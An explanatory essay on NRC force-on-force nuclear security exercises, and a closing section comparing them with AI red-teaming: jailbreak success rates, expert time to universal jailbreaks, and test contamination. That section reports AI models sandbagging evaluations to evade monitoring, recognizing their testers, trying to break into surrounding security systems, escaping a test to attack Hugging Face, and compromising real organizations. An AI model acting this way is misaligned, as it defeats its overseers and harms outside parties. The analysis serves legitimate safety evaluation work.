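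Many of the assumptions come from the people who commission the study. *Red Cell Point Of View* (Baum 2009), a set of slides from Sandia, describes a scoping agreement in which the interested parties settle the threat, the role of any insider, and the number and type of scenarios before the analysis begins. Special-forces experts helped plan the attacks, with enough information about the site to stress its defenses but not so much that the attacks stopped being credible. That compromise is sensible, but it means somebody decides in advance how much the attackers know, and in the ten-route example that decision changes their chance of success from 7.8% to 60%.

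Analysts then combine the simulations with tabletop drills and live exercises to estimate the chance that guards will stop an attack. They can simulate all ten routes to identify which is probably weakest, and use a live exercise to test whether guards on that route behave as assumed in the model. When the simulated and live results differ, as they did at Y-12 in 2003, either could be wrong.

### The dispute over one exercise or two

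In February 2026, the NRC staff asked the commissioners to go back to two exercises per inspection. To save effort, they would have dropped the separate visit to watch a licensee-run exercise. They called two the "optimal" sample size, mostly for practical reasons. A single exercise may end quickly or follow one narrow line of attack, leaving most of the guards with little to do. Two exercises let inspectors watch the guards respond to different scenarios and keep one clumsy simulation from dominating the inspection.

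A second exercise is also a backup, because inspectors may have to return if something spoils the only one. Of the 266 exercises planned in the seven mostly normal years, 9 were indeterminate and another 7 never took place. At that rate, about 6% of single-exercise inspections, or roughly one a year, would produce no usable result. With two exercises, the chance of getting no usable result would be below half a percent if the causes were unrelated, though bad weather could stop both.

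A second exercise would add little to the NRC's work. The laser gear, mock attackers and military advisers are already on site, and the staff estimated that running one exercise instead of two would save about 32 hours, or one day for four people. Adding the second exercise back would lengthen an inspection by 18% to 29%, depending on who writes the scenario. It would raise the chance of exposing a plant that loses one attack in five from 20% to 36%. The estimate leaves out the licensee's costs, which include keeping its extra guards available for longer.

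Several industry representatives told the NRC staff that one NRC-run exercise and one observed licensee-run exercise were already enough for the agency to judge a plant. Some said the proposal could be a step backward that would increase oversight. Others preferred two exercises in one visit if the NRC was going to change its wider inspection program anyway, because separate visits are less efficient.

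The commissioners rejected the staff's proposal in April. They told the staff to keep one exercise per inspection, "consistent with current practice", and gave no other reason. That practice had begun three months earlier, although the commissioners had approved it in 2024. They also kept the NRC's observation of a licensee-run exercise and asked the staff to make it cheaper, for example by sending fewer inspectors, using more technology, and sampling what the guards, attackers and referees do.

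Until 2028, inspectors will see two exercises at each plant per cycle, the same number as under the staff's plan. Separate visits help because one bad week or one unusually good shift is less likely to affect both results. But if guards face an easier attack in the exercise that the licensee runs, the two exercises will expose fewer weak plants than two NRC-run exercises would. After 2028, inspectors will see only one exercise per cycle, run by the licensee.

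The industry could reply that plants are tested more often than inspectors see, because every licensee must hold its own exercise each year. Over three of those and one run by the NRC, the plant that loses one attack in five would have a 59% chance of losing at least one. This is a fair argument if the licensee-run exercises are equally hard and licensees report their losses candidly. The NRC publishes no results that would let outsiders check either condition.

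Lyman opposed the cut from three exercises to two and warned in 2014 of a "slippery slope" toward industry control of the tests. The NRC was then considering a further cut to one by 2017. That cut came nine years late, but his warning has held up well, since the commissioners now plan to end NRC-run exercises.

Still, the number of exercises may matter less than who chooses the attack. At the imaginary plant with ten routes, two exercises on random routes have a 15% chance of producing a loss, while one exercise aimed at the weak route has a 60% chance. Letting licensees write the scenarios could therefore reduce what the NRC learns more than refusing to run a second exercise does.

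## What a pass or fail result leaves out

The published result may be the same whether guards beat an attack easily or barely. Suppose two plants each have to protect a target set of three pumps. At one, a camera picks up the attackers at the outer fence and the guards shoot them there. At the other, the attackers kill half the guards and reach the pump-room door before a guard shoots the last of them. Neither plant loses a pump, so the NRC would call both exercises effective.

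A plant might lose two pumps in an exercise and save the third. NRC documents differ on whether that result is marginal or effective. Critics of pass-or-fail results want the NRC to judge the margin to failure, meaning how close the attackers came to winning.

### Ways to measure the margin

Referees and laser gear already capture much of what an inspector would need. Each measure shows something different, and each can mislead.

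| Measure | What it would tell an inspector | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of the target set lost | How much more the attackers had to destroy | The last element may be much harder to reach than the others |
| Time left before the last element would have fallen | Whether a late alarm or a slow guard would have changed the result | It depends on how long the referees say it takes to get through a door |
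| Guards lost | Whether the defense could have coped with more attackers | Bushes and thin walls stop a laser but not a bullet |
| How far the attackers got | Which layer of the defense stopped them and which layers failed | Some plants deliberately keep their guards close to the vital equipment |

The time guards have to spare is probably the most useful of these, because late detection, weak barriers and slow guards all reduce it. Measuring it would also help with the problem of small samples. Suppose guards across the country stop the attackers an average of four minutes before the last element would fall, with a standard deviation of two minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, guards will lose about 2% of exercises, or about 7% if the average drops to three minutes.

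In a year with 33 exercises, that decline would raise the expected number of losses from about 0.8 to 2.2. The NRC could easily miss it, because the chance of seeing no more than one loss in the worse year would be about one in three. The drop in the average time would be easier to see, because chance alone would produce a drop that large in only about one comparison in 50.

However, a wide margin may only reflect an easy scenario, and a licensee that writes its own scenario could choose an easy one to widen the margin. Guards might also learn to improve the score instead of the defense. If inspectors graded plants on how far the attackers got, for example, guards might rush out to meet them and leave the inner posts empty.

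A plant can pass an exercise and still have deficiencies in its security. The Congressional Research Service reports that 11 of the 23 inspections in 2012 found deficiencies, although the attackers took a complete target set in only one exercise. At least ten inspections therefore found deficiencies at a site whose guards had not been beaten. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* mentions guards who arrived too late at the position from which they were supposed to stop the attackers.

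### The 2012 attempt

In early 2012, the NRC was planning to assess margin to failure. UCS's *Nuclear Plant Security* (2014) says the group urged the agency that March to go ahead, because the new method could distinguish barely adequate performance from strong performance. The NRC adopted a new process in July, but according to UCS, industry pressure had weakened it, and inspectors could discount poor exercise results if a plant did well in other areas of security.

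UCS is a party to this dispute, and the compromise can be defended. Exercises are few and partly artificial, so it makes sense to consider other evidence about a plant. But excellent training records and well-maintained cameras do not make up for guards who reach their posts too late.

In 2014 UCS was still asking the NRC to strengthen its assessment of the margin. The "marginal" label is a crude measure of it, since it at least separates a partial loss from a clean win. The NRC used the label five times in the seven years with full figures and mostly normal exercises. Its public report on 2025 gives no times, casualties or distances. The agency has good reason to keep these details secret for individual plants, because attackers could look for the plant with the narrowest margin, but a national average would be much less useful to them.

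### Why a lost exercise gets the lowest grade

The NRC treats the guards' loss in an exercise as a performance deficiency, meaning the licensee failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Inspectors grade the deficiency by color. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. The NRC has a separate grading procedure for findings from force-on-force exercises.

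The grade determines what the NRC does next. If the finding is Green, the NRC takes no further action once the licensee has corrected the problem. A worse grade can lead to extra inspections, and the NRC can ultimately order a plant to shut down.

All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to Green findings. The NRC staff's paper describes a Green finding as what follows from an ineffective exercise, which suggests that the grade had become almost automatic, though it may not always have been. In 2012, force-on-force inspections produced 19 Green findings and one that was more serious, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it is unclear whether the more serious finding concerned the exercise that guards lost. The staff also list changes in how violations linked to exercise outcomes are treated among the most significant changes to the program since 2004.

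The NRC does not seem to have published a full defense of the Green grade, but its documents suggest the argument that exercises are meant to find weaknesses, and that once a licensee has fixed them, the plant may need no more oversight than any other. UCS's *Nuclear inSecurity* accepts part of this reasoning, noting that a defeat in a mock attack lets the owner make repairs before a real attack.

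The objection is that the lowest severity grade is strange for a defeat that would probably have damaged the reactor core or the used fuel in a real attack. The grade's color makes more sense as a measure of how much extra oversight a plant needs, but most readers will take it to mean how serious the weakness was.

Green findings also cover so many kinds of problems that it is hard to learn much from the totals. In 2025 the NRC issued 57 of them at power plants, including two for mock attacks that guards lost. Most findings of all grades that year concerned cybersecurity. Only the separate count of exercise outcomes showed how often attackers had won.

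### Exercises without a clear result

That count also depends on how one treats the exercises that had no clear result. The table shows the effect for the seven mostly normal years, which included nine indeterminate exercises and seven cancelled ones.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exercises, leaving out indeterminate ones | 8 of 250 | 3.2% |
| Lost and marginal exercises, leaving out indeterminate ones | 13 of 250 | 5.2% |
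| Lost exercises and all indeterminate ones | 17 of 259 | 6.6% |
| Lost exercises and all indeterminate or cancelled ones | 24 of 266 | 9.0% |

The last two rows are worst cases, because guards would surely have won most of the indeterminate and cancelled exercises. Leaving out exercises cancelled for bad weather does little harm, but leaving out indeterminate ones is riskier, because complicated attacks need more simulation and give referees more chances to make mistakes. If hard attacks are more likely to end without a verdict, the published failure rate will be too low.

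Some results are missing only because an inspection was delayed. The NRC could not finish its 2025 inspection of River Bend, a plant in Louisiana, because of a lapse in government funding and an unplanned outage at the site. It completed the inspection, including the exercise, in early 2026.

### Dropping the labels

In February 2026 the NRC staff proposed to stop calling exercises effective or ineffective. A lost exercise would no longer be a performance deficiency or a finding in itself, though inspectors could still issue findings for other deficiencies. Inspectors would check a sample of the licensee's corrections during routine inspections.

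The staff argued mainly that simulations and time-outs can distort how guards perform, so citing a licensee for the result may be unfair. This is a fair point about some exercises, but the NRC could already label a result indeterminate if it was too distorted to judge. Artificial conditions can also help the guards, so any doubt they cast on losses also applies to the wins that the NRC has relied on for years as evidence that plants are secure.

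The staff also made a stronger argument, that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. A licensee that expects a public failure has a reason to fight every difficult feature of an attack, and it might accept harder attacks if losing had milder consequences. The industry agreed and told the staff that the change would put improvements to protective strategies ahead of pass-or-fail outcomes. Saving time was a minor consideration, since the staff estimated that the change would save about two hours of paperwork per case and guards lose about one exercise a year.

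The staff acknowledged, however, that people might see the change as making licensees less accountable for fixing the problems an exercise reveals. It is debatable how much accountability would be lost. A Green finding had few consequences, so removing it would reduce formal pressure only slightly, but it put on record the NRC's judgment that the defense had failed. Without it, the licensee has more say in how to describe the problem, and inspectors may not review every correction.

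The public would lose more, because the series of results that shows whether guards are losing more often would end just as licensees take over more of the testing. The staff said the NRC would no longer make formal decisions about outcomes, so it would have to change the format of its annual report to Congress.

The NRC could avoid this without bringing back the labels. It must still report to Congress every year, and it could publish the number of complete target sets that the attackers destroyed, as it did for 2012 and 2014. It could also publish average margins. That would discourage a win-or-lose mindset more than publishing nothing would, because readers could distinguish narrow wins from easy ones.

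The NRC's commissioners approved the change in April and wrote that outcomes should be "about learning and correcting any weaknesses". They did not say what the public reports should contain. Most of the wider changes to reactor oversight were due to take effect on July 1, but it is unclear whether inspectors have stopped using the labels. The NRC's report on 2025 still uses all four because it describes the program as it was that year. The report on 2026 should show what has replaced them.

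The change also does not automatically apply to the two facilities that process highly enriched uranium, which the NRC oversees under a separate system. The staff said they would pursue similar changes there where appropriate. If the labels remain in use at those sites, they will cover only a tiny part of the old series.

### A new meaning for failure

Lyman claims that under the NRC's proposed security rule, a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island would no longer count as radiological sabotage. The rule's text largely supports this, with some important qualifications.

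The current rule requires a plant's security program to protect against significant core damage and sabotage of used fuel. The NRC's proposal would instead require the program to prevent a release of radioactive material that exceeds certain dose limits. It would also add a definition of a target set as a combination of equipment whose loss would probably lead to a release above those limits.

The proposal gives the limits only by reference to other regulations. An earlier NRC draft set the limit at 25 rem in any two-hour period, five times what a US nuclear worker may normally receive in a year. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the highest dose to anyone outside was less than 0.1 rem, according to official estimates. An attack with the same result would therefore expose the public to far less than the limit.

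Lyman's wording is a little too strong, because the proposal does not change the legal definition of radiological sabotage. It changes what a plant must prevent and what belongs in a target set. The effect on how an exercise is judged could still be much the same. If attackers destroy all three pumps in a target set and the core would melt, they win under the current rules. Under the proposal, they might also have to defeat whatever would keep the radiation inside, so the guards could lose every pump and still succeed.

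A licensee that adopted the new standard would have to identify its "achievable" target sets. These are sets that attackers within the design basis threat could destroy, and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a release above the limits. A set would not qualify if plant staff could still prevent such a release once the attackers could no longer interfere. Some of today's target sets might therefore not count as achievable.

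Existing plants would not have to change anything. The NRC says they would meet the proposed standard by continuing to prevent core damage, but could voluntarily adopt the alternative. Different plants could then have different definitions of failure, which would make a national failure rate very hard to interpret.

The NRC wants a standard that also suits new reactors, some of which have no conventional core to damage. In comments for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, McGuire calls the proposed framework responsible and flexible. Focusing on radiation is also reasonable, since radiation is what would harm the public. But new reactors may not need this change. The NRC asked whether it would benefit them, given that another rule already offers a flexible standard.

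The new standard would also make exercises harder to judge. Referees can see whether the attackers reached a pump, but whether the guards had won would depend partly on a calculation of how much radiation would escape. The licensee would do much of that analysis. The public comment period closed on July 27, 2026, and the standard was still a proposal when Lyman criticized it in September.

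## Whether tested performance holds on an ordinary day

Even a decisive win in a force-on-force exercise shows only how well guards defend a plant when they know an attack is coming. On an ordinary shift, they have every reason to think that one isn't.

Suppose again that attackers need eight minutes to reach their last target and guards need four to reach their posts. In an exercise, an alarm goes off after one minute, everyone believes it, and the guards are in position with three minutes to spare. On an ordinary night, the person watching the screens might spend three minutes deciding that the alarm wasn't set off by a deer, and the guards might take five minutes because nobody was ready to move. They would arrive a minute too late, even though the plant has the same fences, cameras and weapons as in the exercise.

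### How much warning plants get

When the NRC relaunched its exercises in 2004, it told licensees the dates 8 to 12 weeks ahead. According to the NRC's *Proposed Revision to the Notification Process for Force-on-Force Inspections* (2015), the staff had worried that with longer notice, an exercise might reflect a guard force's typical readiness less accurately.

GAO thought the scheduling could still improve guards' performance because the attacks came at predictable times, usually soon after the start of the exercise window (the agreed period in which an attack may begin). Guards who expect an attack within the hour can concentrate harder than anyone can for a whole shift.

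In 2015 the NRC staff asked to lengthen the notice to between 9 and 15 months. Exercises had been clashing with planned shutdowns, deliveries, training and other inspections. More notice would help licensees budget, keep guards within their working-hour limits and bring in referees from other sites. It would also make rescheduling easier. If a storm forced a postponement, the staff had trouble discussing a new date without revealing it too early. In August 2016 the commissioners approved 24 months' notice instead. The NRC does not seem to have announced a change since, and its April 2026 decision on the future of the exercises does not mention notice.

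These are sensible administrative reasons, but they don't address the staff's original worry. The staff said they now had enough experience to deal with that worry, and that watching licensee-run exercises made them more confident in the guards' training. But licensees know the dates of those exercises too, so the exercises are no better at testing guards who aren't expecting an attack.

The longer notice may still matter less than it seems. Ten weeks' notice gives guards time to rehearse, and on the night of the exercise they will be about as alert as guards who have known the date for two years. The extra months are more useful for slow jobs such as replacing equipment. If a licensee makes permanent repairs because inspectors are coming, those repairs also make the plant safer on ordinary days.

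### Why notice cannot explain the fall in failures

Plants also knew about exercises in advance in the 1990s. Lyman writes that owners strengthened their security before the tests, yet 27 of the 57 plants still failed. In 2000 the NRC began forbidding licensees from adding guards or defenses just for an exercise. According to GAO, the program relaunched in 2004 kept that ban and limited the guards in an exercise to the number in the plant's approved security plan. Advance notice has helped plants less in this respect since then, so it cannot by itself explain why they fail far less often than in the 1990s.

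However, advance notice could make the results look too good in both periods. Suppose guards lose 3% of attacks when alert, but 40% on the one shift in ten when they are tired or distracted. Announced exercises, for which guards would be alert, would show a loss rate of 3%. Attackers who came on a random shift would win 6.7% of the time, and those who had learned when guards were tired or distracted would win 40%.

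How much worse a plant would do without warning depends on how much its defense relies on people reacting. At two of the four sites GAO visited, the vehicle barriers across the entrance roads were always closed, and opening them took two officers in different places. At the other two, the barriers generally stood open until an officer closed them. A closed barrier will stop a truck even if the guards react slowly, so exercise results should better predict performance on an ordinary day at plants that rely on such defenses.

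### The night protesters reached the uranium at Y-12

The best-documented failure on an ordinary night also happened at Y-12, the weapons site whose guards had been accused of cheating in mock attacks. Early on July 28, 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that stores the site's highly enriched uranium. They spray-painted slogans on it and splashed it with human blood, according to *IG report finds 'multiple system failures' at Y-12, inept alarm responses* (Huotari, 2012).

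Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security the year protesters broke in, and its alarms went off. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), an officer inside the building checked the alarm with a movable camera, which the rules allowed only if the camera was locked in position. The camera showed the protesters breaking in, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the protesters beat on the wall with a hammer, guards assumed they were maintenance workers, who the guards said often turned up at night without warning.

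Nobody sent a guard promptly. The officer who eventually drove to the building did not notice the protesters until they walked up to the vehicle and surrendered. The officer failed to draw a weapon or secure the area, and let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

Some of the equipment was also broken. A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. The site did not class its cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. A feature on another device would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was not working. Nobody knew how long the feature had been broken, because testers checked only that the device was sending a signal.

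The site relied on guards to check alarms in person instead of making repairs. A senior official thought that overuse of such stopgaps, together with false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. The guard company had also reduced patrols because of budget pressure.

An announced exercise would probably have hidden most of these faults. Guards expecting an attack are less likely to mistake hammering for maintenance, and a manager who knows inspectors are coming has time to fix a camera.

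Before the break-in, officials considered Y-12 one of the better-performing sites of its kind, and reports since at least 2010 had indicated that its security systems worked as intended. But those reports drew on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a DOE review found that the site had a high probability of detecting intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General did not dispute this but noted that the review covered only the alarm system. That system did detect the protesters, but the guards failed to act on its alerts.

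The case does not show that guards can win a mock attack and then fail against real intruders, because the ratings were not exercise results. Y-12 also operates under different rules from nuclear power plants. The protesters never got inside the building, and once the supervisor arrived, the site deployed tactical teams and armored vehicles. Guards would presumably have recognized a heavily armed group sooner, but such a group could have used the same confusion to gain several minutes, which may be all the spare time a protective strategy allows.

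### Sleeping guards and routine inspections

In 2007 a guard at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they waited to respond to an attack. Exelon, which operated the plant, later ended its contract there with Wackenhut, the guards' employer. A radio call could still have woken the guards, so their sleeping would have delayed their response but not necessarily prevented it.

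The NRC's public reports do not show whether Peach Bottom had recently passed an exercise. A pass would not be surprising, because guards are unlikely to fall asleep when they know a mock attack is due that evening.

The NRC had already limited guards' working hours after the September 11 attacks to reduce fatigue. Licensees told GAO that they complied with a maximum of 72 hours in seven days, and most of the guards GAO interviewed said they were not generally tired. But that maximum still allows six 12-hour shifts in seven days, and the guards at Peach Bottom fell asleep after the limit took effect.

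The NRC also checks daily security through routine inspections. GAO read 18 reports on these inspections, and 12 described problems or things to correct, including failures in one site's intrusion sensors. The figures for 2025 look better. NRC inspectors completed their procedure on the testing and maintenance of security equipment 15 times at power plants, with one finding, and their access-control procedure 53 times, with three findings. However, that June the agency told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a licensee performed poorly, so they may have had fewer chances to find faults.

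Licensees also report every quarter on the availability of their intrusion-detection systems. This is the NRC's only numerical performance indicator for security, and unlike an exercise it covers the whole year. The indicator could still be misleading if testers, like those at Y-12, checked that a device was sending a signal but not that it could detect anyone.

The NRC has now approved a new annual inspection of daily security operations, including staffing, the condition of equipment and the correction of known faults. Resident inspectors will carry it out, and the NRC staff set a minimum of 16 hours a year. Because they are based at the plant, resident inspectors are well placed to see how guards behave when there are no visitors. Lyman objects that they are already overwhelmed and have no specialized security training. The NRC staff planned to give them some, but acknowledged that it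 would be limited.

Industry representatives supported combining inspections but worried that too much flexibility would make it hard to prepare for them. Some preparation is legitimate, since a licensee has to find documents and make staff available. But if inspectors want to see an ordinary day, the licensee should not be able to prepare the guards for it.

### What airport tests can and cannot show

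Unannounced tests in other fields have produced much worse results. According to news reports in June 2015, US airport screeners had failed 95% of covert tests in which testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared this with the single failure the NRC recorded in force-on-force exercises in 2014. It called the plant guards' performance reassuring, but noted that the two agencies use different methods.

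Screening bags and defending a plant in an exercise are too different for the gap to be attributed to surprise. A screener has to find one hidden object among thousands of harmless bags, while a guard in an exercise faces people who are openly attacking. A screener also fails by missing one item, whereas guards fail only if the mock attackers destroy a complete target set. A closer comparison would be a test in which someone tried to carry a dummy weapon through the search at a nuclear plant's entrance.

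Measuring the effect of surprise would require testing the same people on the same task with and without warning. The airport result shows only that trained staff can be very bad at spotting a rare threat during routine work. That is relevant to the guards who watch a plant's cameras, but less relevant to how well guards would fight once they knew an attack had begun.

### How much surprise the NRC could restore

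A full mock attack without notice would be dangerous because the guards on duty carry real weapons and might shoot someone they took for a real intruder. The NRC also gives notice so that the licensee can arrange for referees and staff two guard forces without unacceptable overtime.

These reasons explain why the licensee's planners need to know the date. They do not explain why the guards taking part need to know roughly what time the attack will start, or why the licensee should have months to decide who will take part. The NRC could probably remove some of this knowledge safely:

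| What the plant knows | How it helps | What the NRC could do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The week of the exercise | The licensee can rehearse and repair equipment | Shorten the notice, but not eliminate it | More scheduling conflicts |
| Who will take part | The licensee can choose its best guards | Pick a shift at random shortly beforehand | More guards have to keep the week free |
| The likely hour of the attack | Guards can save their concentration for it | Vary the order of day and night attacks, and use longer windows | Everyone spends more time waiting |
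| That an alarm probably means an attack | Guards do not waste time doubting it | Test the response to alarms separately, without warning | Drills may distract guards from real duties |

Separate alarm drills could be especially useful. An inspector could set off a sensor with a supervisor's knowledge and time how long the guards took to identify the cause and reach their posts. Nobody would have to play an armed intruder, and the supervisor could stop the drill if a real incident occurred. Inspectors could also run far more of these drills than mock attacks. If guards responded in time in all of 59 independent drills, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate would be about 5%. The drills would not show whether the guards could defeat attackers, so the NRC would still need force-on-force exercises.

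The NRC could also use exercises to test what happens when guards respond slowly. GAO noted that an exercise ends when the guards stop the attack. If alert guards stop the attackers early, inspectors learn little about the defenses closer to the reactor, which would matter more if the outer guards responded slowly. Nuclear Energy Institute officials told GAO that exercises would be more valuable if the attackers could challenge each layer of the defense, and NRC officials agreed that the idea was worth considering. An exercise could also begin with the attackers already past the outer fence, as if somebody had dismissed the first alarm.

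After 2028, the NRC will observe only exercises that licensees run, and the licensees will presumably choose the dates. The NRC could still require a randomly chosen shift and an unpredictable start time, and its resident inspectors could run alarm drills throughout the year. The NRC has until June 2028 to decide whether to include such measures in its transition plan.

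## The same dispute over red-team results for AI systems

Companies that develop AI models also test their safeguards with mock attacks, and cite the results as evidence that the safeguards work. A red team of people or programs might, for example, try to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack when the developer has trained it to refuse. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. A low rate has the same three possible explanations as a nuclear plant's record: the safeguards may really be better, the model may have learned the test, or the red team may have been too limited.

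OpenAI published a typical figure shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at "Critical", its highest level of cybersecurity capability. The figure comes from tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in these tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request a model did not refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

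That is a large drop, but how much protection it gives depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 30 tries would succeed at least once about 93% of the time. Against the older model, five tries, a sixth as many, would give the same odds. Real tries are not independent, since some attacks may never work and others may always work. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including automated classifiers that look for harmful activity, which may stop a request that the model fails to refuse.

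### How long experts need to break the safeguards

The best evidence of real improvement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI attacked two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for each system. A pass-or-fail score would show no improvement, but the first system took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

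AISI's experts had beaten every system they had tested, so the useful result was how much work each one took to beat. Time measures that margin here, as it could in a force-on-force exercise. Whether a system passes also depends on how long the testers keep trying. Both systems would have passed a five-minute test, only the later one would have passed a one-hour test, and neither would have passed a two-day test.

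AISI has published or contributed to similar results since then. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports AISI's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Penligent, a security company, summarizes OpenAI's account of the tests on GPT-5.6.

| System | Kind of misuse | What AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two leading systems | Biological | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
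| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyber | Sometimes only hours, with success in every round of testing before launch |

These rows do not form a trend, because the systems and the kinds of misuse differ. The two biological results support the first reading, since they came after several companies had added new layers of protection. The cyber results from 2026 show no comparable jump. AISI does not seem to have published a time for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. That time would be the best check on OpenAI's claim that Astra is much more robust.

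Time is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the expert's skill and luck and on what others have already discovered. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required a new one. AISI also warns that getting a model to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

AISI found that differences in model capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Most of the variation seems to come from how much work a developer puts into its defenses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that experts needed five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get past those against other harmful content.

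An average attack success rate would hide that gap. An attacker who wanted help with a pathogen would have no use for a weakness on some other topic. But they could switch to another company's model, and AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The weakest system that can give that help may therefore matter more than the average one.

### Old attacks and new ones

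A developer that discovers a jailbreak can train the model to resist it and then repeat the attack on every later model. OpenAI does this to make sure old jailbreaks stay fixed. The precaution is sensible, but a good score on these tests mainly shows that the model resists attacks the developer already knows about.

Adding old attacks to such a set can also make a model look better. If 10 out of 100 attacks work and the developer adds 900 that it has already fixed, the success rate drops from 10% to 1%, but anyone who knows one of the ten working attacks can still use it. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the size of the set behind its 91.5% figure nor the age of the attacks in it, so it is hard to tell how far this applies to Astra. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming on Astra.

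Attackers who adapt can keep finding new attacks after the earlier ones are fixed, as happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and fixed each one, and AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar attacks. After each round of fixes, the model would presumably have passed a retest on the old jailbreaks, even though the experts would soon find another.

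This is fairly close to the experiment that the NRC has never published, in which the attack changes but the attackers get no stronger. The comparison is imperfect because AISI's experts must have learned about the system from one round to the next, so they were probably stronger by the end, and because OpenAI has not given comparable success rates for old and new attacks. A better comparison would be to give a fresh team the same number of hours against each version of the model and publish both results.

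Someone also has to check the repairs. The unnamed plant that spent $37 million on security had to undergo another NRC inspection. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

### When a model has seen the test or recognizes it

A model can learn a test more literally than guards can, because the answers may be in its training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so a high score indicates a more dangerous attacker. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen test material during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, puts Astra's score on that version at 39.0%.

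The drop from 100% to 39% could mean that Astra had memorized answers to the test, or that the newer flaws, which were all severe, were harder to exploit. Astra also did far better on the newer flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have done from memorized answers.

A model may also work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures, and had inferred the identity of one of its human operators. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught. These results make it harder to rule out that a model refused a jailbreak because it recognized a test, though neither shows that this has happened.

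OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had worked on making Astra stay within its authorized limits, so the improvement may well be real. But a model that recognized the test would also have made no attempts. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need equally tempting situations that look like ordinary work, and some evidence that the model took them as such.

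Models also mistake real systems for test systems. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its model Claude had compromised real organizations. According to The Record, Claude had mistaken the organizations' systems for part of the exercise. A model that cannot reliably recognize the real world probably cannot reliably recognize a test either. This offers some reassurance about the test results, but not about the safety of running the tests.

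### How strong was the red team?

AI developers have no single equivalent of the design basis threat, so a low attack success rate means little unless readers know what resources the red team had.

RAND, a US research institute, proposed something similar in 2024 for protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. It defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker a defender at that level should be able to stop. In ascending order, these are amateurs, professional hackers, criminal syndicates, the routine operations of leading states, and those states' top-priority operations. A company that can stop a criminal syndicate has not shown that it could stop a determined government. RAND's levels concern theft, but jailbreak results also need to be labeled with the kind of attacker the test represented.

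Several limits on the attacker can change a result by a lot:

| Limit on the red team | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Skill | AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its expert spent |
| Access | Davies reports that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones |
| Tools | Better tools and instructions raised one AI agent's score on AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points |
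| Computing budget | AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability |

The last two rows concern AI models that play the attackers, which red teams increasingly use. With AISI's best set-up, an agent reached the same success rate on about an eighth of the computing budget. A red team with a poor set-up and a small computing budget may therefore fail where a real attacker with the same model would succeed, just as unfit mock attackers would make a plant's guards look better than they are.

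Red-team results can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. AISI's experts know far more about jailbreaks than most people who misuse chatbots, so their unbroken record of success does not mean that safeguards are useless. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to defeat may stop nearly everyone else. That protection weakens if attackers can automate the expert's work, and in February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

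### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026, a red team from the startup Cathedral breached Anthropic's defenses, and the two companies could not agree on what the breach meant. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

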